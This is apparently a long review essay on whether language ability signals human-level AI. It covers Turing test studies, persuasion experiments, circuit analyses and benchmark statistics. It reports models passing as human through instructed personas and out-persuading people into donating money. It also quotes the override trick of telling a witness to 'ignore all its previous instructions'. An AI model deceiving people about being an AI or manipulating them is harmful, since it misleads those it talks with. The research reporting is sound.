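Jones and Bergen say a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the person. A machine could also pass because the interrogators weren't paying attention. Jones and Bergen included Weizenbaum's simple program ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators chose the person over ELIZA about three times in four, so most of them were making some effort. Both models passed with the persona, and interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 as the person more often than they chose the real person.

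Strictly speaking, a win rate of 73% means that interrogators could tell GPT-4.5 from a person, since they would have chosen each about half the time if the two had seemed the same. They noticed a difference but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, and some real people would fit it better than others. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

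To find out whether five minutes was too short, they ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 people from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. The interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the short games and still couldn't reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from the person. GPT-5 is newer and generally stronger than GPT-4.5, yet it won less often than GPT-4.5 had among Prolific workers in the short games. The longer games may explain this, but it is also unclear what a win rate above 50% indicates about ability.

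### The tie between ELIZA and GPT-4o

ELIZA won 31 of its 133 short games and GPT-4o won 27 of 125. With so few games, luck could easily produce a gap of several percentage points in either direction, so we should treat this as a tie. Yet GPT-4o is far more capable. It can translate a contract, write a working program and explain a tax form, while ELIZA can do little more than turn people's words back into questions.

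Some of the interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human said it was too rude or too sarcastic to be an AI. They expected an AI to sound like a helpful assistant, as GPT-4o does unless instructed otherwise. ELIZA was too primitive to sound like that, which helped it pass as human.

The prompt made a bigger difference than the choice of program. The persona raised the share of tests in which GPT-4.5 was taken for a human from 36% to 73%, though it didn't improve the model's mathematics or memory. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 didn't do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4o, without a persona, was taken for a human 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA. In an earlier two-party test, with a persona, it had managed 77%. The two-party format is easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 21% clearly isn't the best GPT-4o can do.

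Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine a pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and a language model without any would fail at once by saying it was an AI. They also point out that superficial features such as word choice can make a machine lose but aren't enough to make it win, because it has to seem more human than a real person does. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 converses well. But if a machine can lose for superficial reasons, failing the test is weak evidence that it lacks ability. A fail can rule out human-level ability only if nearly all human-level systems would pass, and a very able system that wrote like a polished assistant would fail.

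In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen drew a narrower conclusion from the effect of the prompt. He suggested that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. That would be a gap in functional competence, since people constantly have to judge what their listeners expect.

### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but most interrogators just chatted. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, so there was very little aggressive probing, in Dennett's terms. When interrogators explained their choices, they mostly mentioned how a witness wrote or how the conversation flowed.

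Eight messages allow about four questions and four answers, so even a determined interrogator would have had little chance to probe. The system in the earlier example, which is hopeless at 5% of subjects, would have an 81% chance of getting through four random questions unexposed, and a 57% chance of getting through the eleven or so in a 15-minute game. The longer games therefore show that the models can keep up a conversation for 15 minutes, but they show little about whether the models have such gaps.

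The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all its previous instructions. Few people did this, though, and they may have been better judges to begin with. Not knowing something was another good sign that a witness was human. So past a certain point, more knowledge makes the game harder for a machine, because it has to hide what most people wouldn't know, much as Turing's imaginary machine got a sum wrong.

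### A test in Finnish and a test by voice

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail a Turing test in Finnish because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In an earlier study, even Somali immigrants' children who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

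In each of 36 games, a judge put written questions to a person and to the model and saw the two answers together. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, with about five questions in each. 17 judges correctly told the person from the model, 16 got it wrong, and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The model passed, although Segersven and Henttonen had predicted in a preregistration that it would not.

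However, a small study makes passing easier, because a machine passes if the judges' accuracy does not differ significantly from chance. With 36 games, the margin of error is wide enough that Finnish judges in general might be right two-thirds of the time. The study also did not include a weak program like ELIZA to show that these judges could identify a machine at all.

Their mistakes do show that they weren't simply guessing. When they tried to tell people from machines by style, the part of an answer that depends most on formal competence, they were wrong more often than right, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did better when they went by memories, tastes and feelings, or by what they knew about how language models behave.

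Segersven and Henttonen also let the model write its own persona. They gave it the description of the experiment that human participants received and asked it for instructions that would help a language model pass. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. The model passed with these instructions, which is some evidence against Bergen's suggestion, at least for newer models.

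They conclude that the Turing test measures whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, and that critics who dismiss this as mimicry underestimate the competence it takes. In a test they cite among rock climbers, a language model handled the slang and the facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A system can evidently pass in one social world and fail in another, so a single pass is weak evidence of general ability.

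Machines have done much worse when judges could hear them. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people from ten countries and regions talking with nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the conversations lasted less than a minute. By September 2025, 397 people had listened to recordings and judged whether a speaker was human or a machine, making 2,968 judgments in total. The listeners took the systems for human in only 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

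Other listeners rated the recordings on 18 qualities. The systems were nearly as good as people at being logical and remembering what had been said, but their rhythm was too regular, they rarely hesitated or said "um", and they expressed emotion poorly. The researchers had left out many human recordings with interruptions because the systems couldn't interrupt, so people might recognize the systems even faster in an ordinary telephone call. Newer voices may well sound more natural. The failure is weak evidence about progress toward human-level AI, since a person with a flat voice and no hesitations could be as intelligent as anyone.

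### Longer and harder versions

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, think researchers should make the Turing test harder instead of abandoning it. They compared two versions. In the simple one, a paid worker chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always a machine. In the harder one, the worker had five minutes to compare a person with a machine, and both humans' pay doubled if the worker chose correctly, so the human witness had a reason to help. An ordinary language model could pass the simple version but failed the harder one. Because the time, the comparison and the pay all changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most.

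Rahimov and colleagues criticise Jones and Bergen's games for being short, offering no bonus and having the same people switch between roles. They also think that a test must be flawed if ELIZA fools nearly a quarter of interrogators. They cite an experiment with no time limit, in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games partly address the complaint about length, but not the lack of a bonus to motivate participants.

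Rahimov and colleagues also claim that a machine should never beat real people at this test, and that results above 50% therefore mean the experiment was badly run. That doesn't follow, because in a contest between two real people, one can seem more human than the other most of the time.

Current models can pass a Turing test with casual judges in a fairly short conversation. Jones and Bergen agree that the results might be different in tests lasting an hour or more, with experts who have practised and have a stake in the answer. None of these experiments gave a recent model such a test.

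Rahimov and colleagues propose going further by having the witnesses build websites, make presentations and place orders online. The human witness might be an expert programmer, for example. A machine that did about as well as the human witnesses at all these tasks would be much closer to human-level. But the evidence would come mainly from the websites and presentations, and the conversation would be little more than a way of assigning the work.

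### Persuading people to act

Adults more often talk to change what someone believes or does than to pass for human, so persuasion is a more direct test of functional competence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

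This is better evidence of mastery than a Turing test result for two reasons. The measure includes what listeners did with their money, so it depends less on their ideas about how machines talk. The AI systems were also compared with experts, whereas Jones and Bergen's human witnesses were students and online workers with no special skill at seeming human. On these tasks, AI systems perform well above the level of a competent adult.

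It doesn't follow that these systems are close to human level at everything else. Someone who can talk strangers into giving money usually understands people well, so we would expect them to be good at many other things that involve people. But a machine might persuade by having a relevant fact ready for every objection, or by never getting tired or annoyed. Chollet's warning about chess programs applies here too, because a developer could train a system specifically to persuade. If these results hold up, they may show that a system's skill in using language can exceed its general ability, which would make language a misleading measure of that ability.

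### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

Chen and colleagues say that AI has reached human level, and they place conversation in the lowest of their three tiers of evidence, below olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems. They hold that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates, as it does when we get to know a person. The Turing test results support putting conversation in the lowest tier. LLaMa-3.1-405B passed, though it came out in 2024, before any language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A system can therefore reach the lowest tier while still well short of the next.

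They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body, goals of its own or fast learning. They point out that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent. On learning speed, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Here they agree with Legg and Hutter and disagree with Chollet.

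Philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous report of the article thought parts of its argument were hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, then treat it as a bias to insist on tasks that involve the body. Will Conner objected that an alien who spoke to us only by radio might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. He thought general intelligence could well include forming new goals in new situations. Both are serious objections to the argument as a whole, but neither casts doubt on the test results.

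In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for artificial general intelligence. Citing Legg and Hutter, they say the term originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They distinguish this from good results on well-known tests, which developers can train for. They give the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and inexpert judges. This objection is strong against the first tier but weaker against the second, since each year's olympiad has new problems.

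They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But that is a forecast, and employers can be slow to adopt even very capable systems. Their list of what models lack, such as persistent goals and reliability on long tasks, describes the systems of early 2026 and may soon be out of date.

Their more lasting argument is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from those without, even when the photographs are new, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason as we do. In a study that Quattrociocchi worked on, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people often withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers. This is a good reason not to infer too much from agreement on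 easy cases. Yet the researchers found the difference by studying behaviour in harder cases, so behaviour can reveal a great deal if the tests are good enough.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to comparing people and language models only by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. He says we don't fully know how minds work, but we built language models and know that they work by statistical prediction, which explains what they do without assuming any intelligence. Before accepting that a machine was generally intelligent, he would want evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but his standard seems to rule it out for any computer program, because a program's mechanism accounts for everything it does. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain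 how it arrives at a particular proof. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that we still lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher who commented, gave a better reason for treating machines differently. In a grocer's shop, we can recognize fruit at a glance. If we learned that many people had been working hard to make things that only look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, we can without prejudice treat the same fluent answer as good evidence of intelligence from a person and weaker evidence from a machine that developers have trained on human answers. The earlier calculation, in which training for a test reduced the value of a pass, used the same reasoning. It supports demanding more evidence from machines, which harder tests can supply.

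Maudlin goes further, using a stored table like Blockhead's to argue that no output could be enough to show intelligence. He adds that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

*Turing cycles* (2026) disputes the question more than the answer, and criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. If human-level intelligence is a loose collection of abilities, a model can have some of them at a human level and lack others. Conversation would then be good evidence about the abilities people use when they chat, and researchers would have to test the rest separately.

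## Experiments on grammar, reasoning and world knowledge in language models

Researchers can test a model's grammar and reasoning separately, and they can look inside the model to see whether the same parts do both. If the same parts did both, training that improved grammar would tend to improve reasoning too, and good prose would be fair evidence of good reasoning.

### The gap in 2023 and what remains of it

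In an account first circulated in 2023, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Much of their evidence on grammar came from tests such as BLiMP, which pairs a correct sentence with a similar incorrect one and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. For example, "The truck has clearly tipped over" should get a higher probability than "The truck has ever tipped over". One small model, trained on about as much language as a child might hear, scored 86%, against 89% for people. Models even handled a construction that occurred only 58 times in 7 billion sentences.

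They listed many functional failures. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but did badly with three digits, and GPT-4 still made mistakes in arithmetic with large numbers. Models stated falsehoods, changed their answers when someone reworded the question, and contradicted themselves, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." One model did worse than chance on false-belief stories once researchers added simple controls, such as telling the absent character where the object now was. Models could recognise the pattern in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble concluding that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be too.

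Much of this is now out of date. Models have since reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, which averaged 85% on language tasks and 81% on reasoning about the physical world. Some failures have lasted longer. Mahowald and colleagues observed that a person can update what they know after hearing one sentence, while a developer has to find and edit the fact in a model's parameters. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which reflects much the same weakness.

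How the gap narrowed is more informative than its size. According to Mahowald and colleagues, models learned grammar by predicting text and their scores levelled off high, while functional skills often needed extra training or outside tools. Reasoning has improved greatly since then, but grammar scores had little room left to rise. The claim that formal competence tracks progress has therefore failed for several years, and a tester who followed only grammar would have missed most of the progress.

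Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, questioned whether such tests separate language from thought. Someone with aphasia can demonstrate good reasoning without words, for instance by composing music. A language model receives its problems as text, so it may fail because it misread the question or succeed because of some verbal association. One way around this problem is to examine which parts of the model produce its answers.

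### Tracing the parts that carry a task

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) treats a model as a network of parts joined by connections. The parts include attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each word. A circuit is a small set of these connections that is enough for the model to do a particular task.

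To find a circuit, Hanna and colleagues start with two inputs that call for different answers. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". They record the model's internal activity on both, then estimate how much the answer to the first would change if a given connection carried the activity from the second. Testing every connection would take too long, so they calculate the estimates from how strongly the answer responds to small changes at each point. They rank the connections by importance and keep enough of the top-ranked ones to reproduce at least 85% of the model's performance when all the others carry activity from the second input.

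To illustrate that percentage with invented numbers, suppose the full model gives plural verbs 0.8 more probability than singular ones after "keys", and 0.8 less after "key". If the circuit alone gives plural verbs 0.56 more probability after "keys", it has recovered (0.56 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8), or 85%, of the gap between the full model's results for "key" and "keys".

They did this for five tasks of each kind, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

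| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
| Make a verb agree with its subject | Work out who received something |
| Choose "he" or "she" to fit a noun such as "heroine" | Remember which object is in which box |
| Choose between "never" and "ever" | Give the colour of an object in a list |
| Say what type of thing a rose is | Choose a year in which a war could have ended |
| Form the plural of an invented word, "trult" | Name a country's capital |

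The circuits were small, ranging on average from 0.7% of a model's connections for verb agreement to 3% for object colours. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number found in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 1,000 connections that share 200 have an overlap of 200/1,800, or 0.11. The median overlap between a formal and a functional circuit was also 0.11, as was the median between two functional circuits. If models had anything like the human language network, the formal circuits would overlap heavily with one another, but their median overlap was only 0.15.

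Hanna and colleagues tested whether functional circuits overlap with formal ones only because the questions are in English. They used bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" and a task of repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, so the English wording explains little of the overlap. Most of the overlap came from the multilayer perceptrons, which all the circuits used.

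Hanna and colleagues got different results when they tested each task's circuit on other tasks. Formal circuits recovered a median of 11% of the performance on other formal tasks, and functional circuits recovered 14% on other functional tasks. When circuits of one kind were tested on tasks of the other kind, the medians were only 1% and 5%. When the researchers grouped the tasks by these results, all the formal tasks were in the same group. They concluded that the models had no single language region, but that their mechanisms for formal tasks had something in common.

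This is fairly weak evidence of separation, since 11% is a small transfer. The method also limited the researchers to fairly small models and to problems with very short answers. They chose models that had received only pretraining, partly because Mahowald and colleagues had analysed that kind. Some models were bad at some tasks. One named the right object in the box only 42% of the time, and it is hard to say what a circuit for a task means in a model that usually fails it.

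### A clearer division in larger models

Han and colleagues found a much sharper division in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning, they identified the 0.1% of artificial neurons that mattered most. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with activity from an altered version of the problem and measured how much worse the model did on other tasks.

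| Neurons disrupted | Average drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Average drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left most of the reasoning intact, much as in the patients with damaged grammar. Disrupting the neurons for physical reasoning led models to wrong conclusions, which they still expressed in well-formed sentences. A reader who judged those models by their prose could not have told that anything was wrong. This is good evidence that formal competence isn't sufficient for reasoning in machines, and unlike in the human cases, the experimenters controlled the damage.

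GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, showed the division between language and everything else but not the finer division among kinds of reasoning. Parts specialised for different kinds of reasoning therefore seem to occur in models that can do the tasks. One reason for some caution is that Fedorenko is an author and the results support her own account of the brain.

A separate team, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), reached a similar result for arithmetic in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They found that five small models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but different circuits when they only had to spell out the same expression in words. The circuits thus depended more on the task than on the notation. The circuits for deciding which part of an expression to calculate first also had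 little in common with those for the linguistic tasks, even though that decision resembles working out the structure of a sentence.

Researchers disagree more about how models organise language itself. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports more overlap among grammatical tasks than Hanna and colleagues found. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes the circuits for different language functions as densely entangled, although damaging them can cause quite specific failures.

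Even if grammar and reasoning depend on separate parts, more text and larger models can improve both together. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) looked for this pattern in six sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. Grammar scores levelled off early, and the largest model scored 82% on grammar and 76% on a set of functional tests. Models that compressed text better also tended to do better on the functional tests, with a correlation of magnitude 0.68, but with only six models, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance.

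### Similarity to the human language network

Researchers can also measure how closely a model's activity resembles a brain's. They give a model and a person in a scanner the same story, then fit a simple formula that predicts the person's brain activity from the model's internal activity. If the formula also predicts brain activity for a story it wasn't fitted to, the model must contain some of the information that drives the brain's response.

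In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared models of eight sizes with the human language network at 34 points during training, over 300 billion tokens. Similarity to the network rose with the models' formal competence and was less closely related to functional competence. Functional scores kept improving after the similarity had largely stopped rising. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that a model began to write well-formed prose after 5 to 13 billion tokens, and at that stage also began to predict activity in the left side of the brain better than in the right. Its scores on school mathematics and common sense didn't follow the same course.

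This fits the brain studies, which also imply that similarity to the brain's language network is a poor sign of human-level AI, because even a perfect copy of that network would do little arithmetic or logic. The measurements of similarity are also open to dispute. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) cites a reanalysis by Feghhi and others as a reason to doubt that predicting brain activity well shows that a model works the same way as a brain.

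Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, went beyond correlation by trying to remove the similarity between models and the brain. They trained three small models to keep predicting text while making their internal activity useless for predicting brain scans. The scans came from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but with scans shuffled to no longer match the text. They kept only the pairs in which both copies predicted text about equally well but one matched the brain significantly worse.

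Merlin and Toneva then tested the pairs on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning and related matters. Overall, the copies that had kept their similarity to the brain scored higher significantly more often. But GPT-2 showed no significant difference with the *Harry Potter* scans and inconsistent results with the radio stories. When they averaged over all the models and looked at grammar, meaning or reasoning alone, none of the differences was significant. They also trained models to resemble the brain more closely, and these outperformed the comparison copies in every setting, though not always the original models.

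Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is important for linguistic competence. Another explanation is that a reader's brain activity reflects grammar and meaning, so training a model to hide information about that activity also removes some information about grammar and meaning. Their score counts how often one copy of a model beat another, so it doesn't measure how much competence the models lost. It is also weak evidence about thought, because even the reasoning tests include items such as spotting whether a sentence contains a negation. The most useful result for judging indicators may be a side effect of the experiment, which is that two models predicted the same text about equally well even though one contained less of the information that the language tests were designed to detect.

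### A board game learned from lists of moves

If predicting text forces a model to represent what the text is about, its language should be a better guide to its other abilities. Kenneth Li and his colleagues tested that premise in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The researchers trained a small network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They never showed it a board or told it the rules.

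The network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li's team showed that it hadn't simply memorised games by training another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible first moves. That copy still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time when tested on normal games.

They then trained a probe, a small second network that predicts the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. It was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter when the first network was untrained. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so they also changed the activity until the probe's output showed a flipped disc. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board. On average, it made 0.12 errors about which moves were now legal, compared with 2.68 without the change to its activity.

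In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe could read over 99% of squares correctly if it classified them as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), however, argues that the network works out the board using many local rules, each covering a particular pattern of moves, rather than one general procedure.

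The experiments show that a network can build a usable picture of a situation just by predicting symbols, which counts against the strongest form of the octopus argument. But Othello has only 64 squares and a few exact rules, and 20 million random games cover it far more evenly than the internet covers subjects like kitchens or friendships. A model trained on ordinary text may have a good picture of some subjects and almost none of others.

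### Street maps with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and his colleagues showed that a network can make accurate predictions even when its internal map is wrong. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes appeared to have learned the map, because it proposed a legal next turn almost 100% of the time and a probe could tell which junction it had reached in about 91% of cases.

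Vafa's team then checked whether the network's predictions were consistent. Two routes to the same junction, with the same final destination, allow the same turns from then on. The network treated such pairs as equivalent only about 10% of the time. The map that the researchers drew from its directions included streets that don't exist, some of which ran over others.

The faults mattered when the network had to make a detour. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, the share of journeys it completed correctly fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. If a journey has 40 turns, the chance of at least one forced detour is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, so a fall of that size would mean that the network nearly always failed after one.

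A network trained on random journeys did much better, treating equivalent routes alike about half the time. It had also seen far more data, so randomness alone may not explain the improvement. Vafa's team found similarly that training on random Othello games produced a more consistent representation of the board than training on championship games. Experts' moves and shortest routes leave out most of what could happen. Much writing is also selective, because people seldom mention what everyone knows.

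In 2025 Vafa and another group trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. They then adapted it to predict the forces on the planets. The predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and they implied different laws for different samples of solar systems.

Most of these networks are tiny compared with the models people use, and each learned only one subject. This makes the experiments possible, because the researchers could inspect every part of a network and had the true map to compare with. The experiments can show that good prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the world, but not how often the largest models have the same fault. Vafa's team did test larger language models, including GPT-4, on seating puzzles. Some of the models solved them well but still treated equivalent descriptions of a seating arrangement as different.

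People's mental maps of their own cities also contain errors, so a flawed map doesn't by itself put a model below human level. But a taxi driver who reaches a closed road can usually find another route.

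## Statistics across benchmarks

Grammar and reasoning can be separate abilities inside a model, but they might still improve together in practice. Researchers test the correlation claim, that systems with better language tend to have more general ability, by comparing many models on many benchmarks.

### How one number can summarise many tests

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single quality, general intelligence or g, accounted for it. Psychologists study such patterns with factor analysis. They make a table with a row for each person and a column for each test, then look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for most of the differences between the rows. If people who score high on one test usually score high on all of them, one number per person can replace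 the whole row with little loss of information.

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the largest share of the variation. If every pair of k tests has the same positive correlation r, that share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For four tests that all correlate at 0.9, the share is (1 + 2.7)/4, or 92.5%. For four unrelated tests it is still 25%, since each test accounts for a quarter of the variation. A high share is therefore less impressive when there are only a few tests.

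A large general factor means that the tests rank their subjects in much the same order, but it doesn't show how capable any of them are. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, mention that researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans, so finding one in language models doesn't suggest that they are close to human level. But it does matter for indicators, because if all tests rank models alike, a language test will rank them about as well as any other.

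### What the studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variation. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The language modelling factor combined tests of text prediction with BLiMP, which tests grammar using pairs of sentences, so it is close to formal competence.

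Across 29 models, language modelling correlated at only 0.22 with reasoning, and with so few models the true figure could be zero or as high as about 0.5. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning. GPT-NeoX was the best model at language modelling but below average at reasoning. These results suggest that formal competence is a poor guide to reasoning and comprehension a moderate one. However, two OpenAI models scored more than 3 on the reasoning factor and no other model scored much above 1, so the factor mainly separates those two from the other 27. The models also all date from early 2023 or before.

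Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which they got by taking 3,862 from a public website and removing near-copies. Each model had scores on 12 tests, chosen to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, including reading and writing. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores. Reading and writing merged with specialised knowledge instead of forming a separate factor. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only what the models have learned.

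The labels on these tests are debatable. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, such as what a woman does next with a bucket and a dog that doesn't want a bath. Ilić and Gignac counted it as a test of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues labelled it as knowledge, but in their results it grouped with comprehension. A correlation between "language" and "reasoning" therefore depends partly on how researchers sort the tests.

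In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied models that had only been pretrained. They interpreted the first component as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. Within a family of similar models, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

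Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses scores from a public leaderboard. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six kinds of creative work, such as storytelling. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses five well-known tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The newest study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), uses leaderboard scores from July 2026.

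| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

The methods differ, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Some of Zhu's 96 "models" are the same model with different settings. But all the percentages are high. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores.

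Zhu also checked whether other tests could predict results on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. A plain average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in these results. This is good evidence for the correlation claim, at least if "language" means functional competence. The evidence would be stronger if Zhu had predicted all four results from academic tests alone, but the average used to predict each one included the other three. The study provides no evidence about formal competence, because none of the 12 tests measures grammar.

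### Text prediction and benchmark scores

If predicting text well requires most other abilities, models that compress text better should score higher on benchmarks. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested this on about 30 models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area, they measured how many bits per character a model needed to compress recent text from that area, such as mathematical papers for mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits tended to have higher average scores in the area, and the correlation was almost perfect, at about −0.95.

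That seems to contradict the correlation of 0.22 that Burnell and colleagues found between language modelling and reasoning. One explanation is that Huang's team studied models that had only been pretrained, while Burnell's sample included some that had also been trained to follow instructions. Those models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. Such training rewards useful answers, which often differ from what would come next on a web page. Huang's team also matched the text to the ability, so results for the hard words in mathematical papers weren't averaged with results for all other kinds of writing.

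Compression therefore seems to indicate what a model has gained from pretraining much better than what it can do after later training, which nearly all the models people use have had. Even for pretrained models, the relationship between compression and ability may not be linear. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) reports that a logarithmic curve describes programming ability better, so the same improvement in compression need not bring the same gain in ability at every stage.

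### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken the same set of tests, because developers stop using old ones and add new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI combines them in its Capabilities Index. The method comes from a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which, as Zhu notes, put 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

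1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. For example, suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1. One model takes only the easy test and scores 88%, so its capability is about 2. Another takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. We can compare them because other models have taken both tests, and their scores show how much harder the hard one is. The units are arbitrary; Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

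The formula also shows why easy tests can't reliably separate the best models. On the easy test, a model with a capability of 5 should score 99.3% and one with a capability of 6 should score 99.8%. A few badly worded questions could hide that difference, so the index has to rely on harder tests.

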